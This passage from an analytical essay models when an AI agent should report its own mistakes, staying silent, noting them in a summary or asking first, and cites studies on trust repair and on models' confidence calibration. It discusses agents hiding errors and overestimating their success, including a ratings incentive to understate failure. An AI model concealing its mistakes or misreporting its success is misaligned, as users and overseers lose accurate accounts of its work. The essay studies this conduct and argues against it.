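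Apologies are less useful than repairs. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's expressions of apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. According to research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more sharply than simpler responses do. An agent should therefore not promise to avoid repeating a mistake unless it is sure it can.

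A system can regain people's confidence just by doing its work well. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot and bet money on either its next attempt or a coin toss. Their confidence in the robot recovered after they saw it succeed, even though it did not apologize.

Findings conflict on whether an agent should blame itself or outside causes for a mistake. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* found slightly more trust repair when an AI doctor blamed itself than when it blamed outside causes (3.99 versus 3.77). *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which blaming outside causes worked best. Either way, an agent should give the true cause, because a false one would lead the user to check the wrong things.

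In most of these experiments, people saw the error or learned of it from someone else, so the results support admitting a mistake that the user will discover anyway. Disclosing a mistake that the user would never have found may well reduce their trust, but that is a benefit if they trusted the agent too much.

### Is disclosure a duty?

One objection to the whole calculation is that an agent owes its user the truth, whatever the consequences. An accountant who moves a client's money into the wrong account and back again ought to mention it, even if the client loses nothing. The money belongs to the client, who is entitled to know what happened to it and to decide whether to keep the accountant. On this view, silence is wrong however high *q* is.

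The calculation also counts only the user's costs. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed someone from a waiting list while exploring a booking system, then found that it couldn't restore their place. That person had no connection with the agent or its user. A report might have little value to the user but still be the only way for that person to learn why they lost their place.

A designer can accept this objection and still use the model, by requiring the agent to disclose every mistake of its own and using the model only to decide when and how. With the figures above, removing silence from the options means the user loses at most 0.2 per mistake, which is the loss from a line about a repair that was certain to work. Dokme's benchmark follows much the same approach.

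The rule becomes a burden if it covers every small mistake. An agent that mistypes a word in its own draft and immediately deletes it has changed nothing the user cares about, so it has nothing to disclose. If it corrects the same error in 40 customer records, it can report all the corrections in one line. Without such limits, an important report would appear among dozens of trivial ones, and users would soon stop reading the reports, as they do with permission prompts.

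Defenders of the duty could reply that a line nobody reads isn't disclosure. The model should include this too. Let *r* be the chance that the user reads the line, and suppose that an unread report of a failed repair costs 200, the same as silence. The expected cost of a report at the pause becomes

0.2 + (1 − *q*) × [*r* × (40 + *d*) + (1 − *r*) × 200]

With *q* at 0.9 and *d* at 10, a user who reads every line of the summary faces an expected cost of 5.2. If they read only half the lines, the cost rises to 12.7, and interrupting at once, at a cost of 7, becomes the best choice, provided they read the interruption. The summary is the better option only if they read at least 88 per cent of such lines. A designer who wants to avoid interruptions should therefore put the agent's own mistakes at the top of the summary, separate from routine news, and keep them there until the user has seen them.

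A standing notice that the agent can make mistakes does not meet the duty, because it doesn't say what went wrong. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes but responded better to guidance on checking the results. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least sometimes.

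A stricter version of the duty would require consent before every repair. For an easy correction to a record, asking for consent adds 3 to the expected cost when *q* is 0.9, and the user gets the same information from a report.

### Can anyone know the costs?

Nobody has measured the 200, the 40 or *d*. An agent would struggle to list the consequences of one wrong address, let alone estimate how much harm each would do. An exact threshold like 0.9987 could therefore give a designer false confidence.

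But some of the conclusions hardly depend on the figures. With *d* = 10, changing one cost at a time gives:

| Change | Silence is best above | Asking first is best below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9987 | 0.84 |
| An undisclosed failure costs 100, not 200 | 0.9960 | 0.84 |
| A line in the summary costs 1, not 0.2 | 0.9933 | 0.86 |
| Asking costs 4, not 7 | 0.9987 | 0.90 |
| Asking costs 10, not 7 | 0.9987 | 0.78 |

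In every row, silence is the best choice only when the success rate is above 99 per cent, so a designer can reject it without knowing the costs precisely. The decision to ask first depends much more on the costs. If a repair has an 85 per cent chance of success, the agent should ask first when asking costs 4 but only report the repair when asking costs 10.

Users could settle such cases by setting thresholds themselves. A user can tell an agent, "Message me at once about payments or anything you sent outside the company, and list the rest at the end," without having to quantify the harm of a failed repair. Zhu and colleagues recommend few non-urgent interruptions by default, which would put most reports in the summary at the end.

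People also want different amounts of detail. *PrefIx* (2026) includes one simulated user who wants only a short notice of a failure and another who asks for the cause and a remedy. Both profiles are invented, so they don't show how common each preference is, but an agent could easily serve both with a short notice that the user can expand to read the explanation.

User-set thresholds are flawed because people choose them before they know what will go wrong. Mittal and colleagues found that users often did not remember kinds of failure they had experienced until they read concrete scenarios. Someone who has never heard of a silent mistake may set the threshold for messages too high, and an agent that obeys the setting gives them little reason to lower it.

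Thresholds should therefore control when and how the agent reports its mistakes, but every mistake should still go into a record the user can open. After a month, the agent could show how many immediate messages a different setting would have produced, much as Outlook Mobile Manager's simulator did for email. The user could then choose a setting based on mistakes their own agent had made rather than imaginary ones.

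### Can an agent judge its own repair?

The hardest objection to answer is that the model relies on the judgement of an agent that has just shown poor judgement. The agent must notice its mistake before it can apply the model, and must then estimate *q* and *d*. An agent that learns from users' ratings might also learn to estimate *q* generously, because admitting errors can lower those ratings.

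The models that overestimated their finished programming work were no better at judging it partway through. Kaddour and colleagues asked them for estimates at several points during each task. Confidence fell in 71 per cent of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, models' stated confidence after physical tasks differed from their accuracy by 9 to 35 percentage points on average. The choice between silence and a report depends on whether the chance of failure exceeds 0.13 per cent, so even the best of these models could not choose reliably.

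An outside check can replace part of the agent's judgement. Suppose separate software compares the repaired record with a backup and always detects a failed repair. With *q* at 0.9 and *d* at 10, nine repairs in ten need only a line in the summary. For the tenth, the agent asks the user, at an expected cost of 8.2, assuming its failed attempt did no further damage. The average cost is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1.0

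Without the check, the best option cost 5.2, so the check is worth up to 4.2. It also takes none of the user's attention. It works well when the right answer is whatever the record contained before, but a backup doesn't show whether the user wanted the new address under Anna Berg or Maria Berg.

A second language model could judge a wider range of repairs, but it may miss the same faults as the first. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict whether programming tasks would succeed, all three made the same prediction for 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were right. When the models were told to look for faults, they all agreed on 44 per cent of the tasks and were right in 38 per cent of those cases. Even then, agreement between models is weak evidence that a repair has worked.

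A checker also raises false alarms. If an agent makes mistakes in 2 per cent of its jobs, and a checker catches 80 per cent of the mistakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good jobs, about three alarms in four will be false. The agent should therefore look into each alarm before telling the user about it.

Where no good check exists, a designer can make the agent's defaults more cautious. One way is to use the lower of the agent's two estimates of its chance of success, one made before the work and one after. In Kaddour's tests, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 42 to 32 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 31 for Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining gap is far too large to justify not interrupting the user.

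Ruling out silence altogether is safer, because wrongly staying silent loses far more than reporting unnecessarily. An agent that reports a repair with a true *q* of 0.999 loses 0.05, while one that stays silent about a repair with a true *q* of 0.9 loses 14.8, almost 300 times as much.

The agent still needs an estimate of *q* to decide whether to ask first, and caution has a higher expected cost there. Suppose a designer caps the agent's estimate of *q* at 0.8. With *d* = 10, the agent will then ask before every repair, at an expected cost of 8.2. That is 3 more than the expected cost of a report at the pause when the true *q* is 0.9. When the true *q* is 0.7, a report has an expected cost of 15.2, so asking reduces the cost by 7. If every repair has one of these two values of *q*, the cap is worthwhile when more than 30% have the lower value. A developer could estimate that share by checking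 a sample of the agent's past repairs, without relying on the agent's opinion of them.
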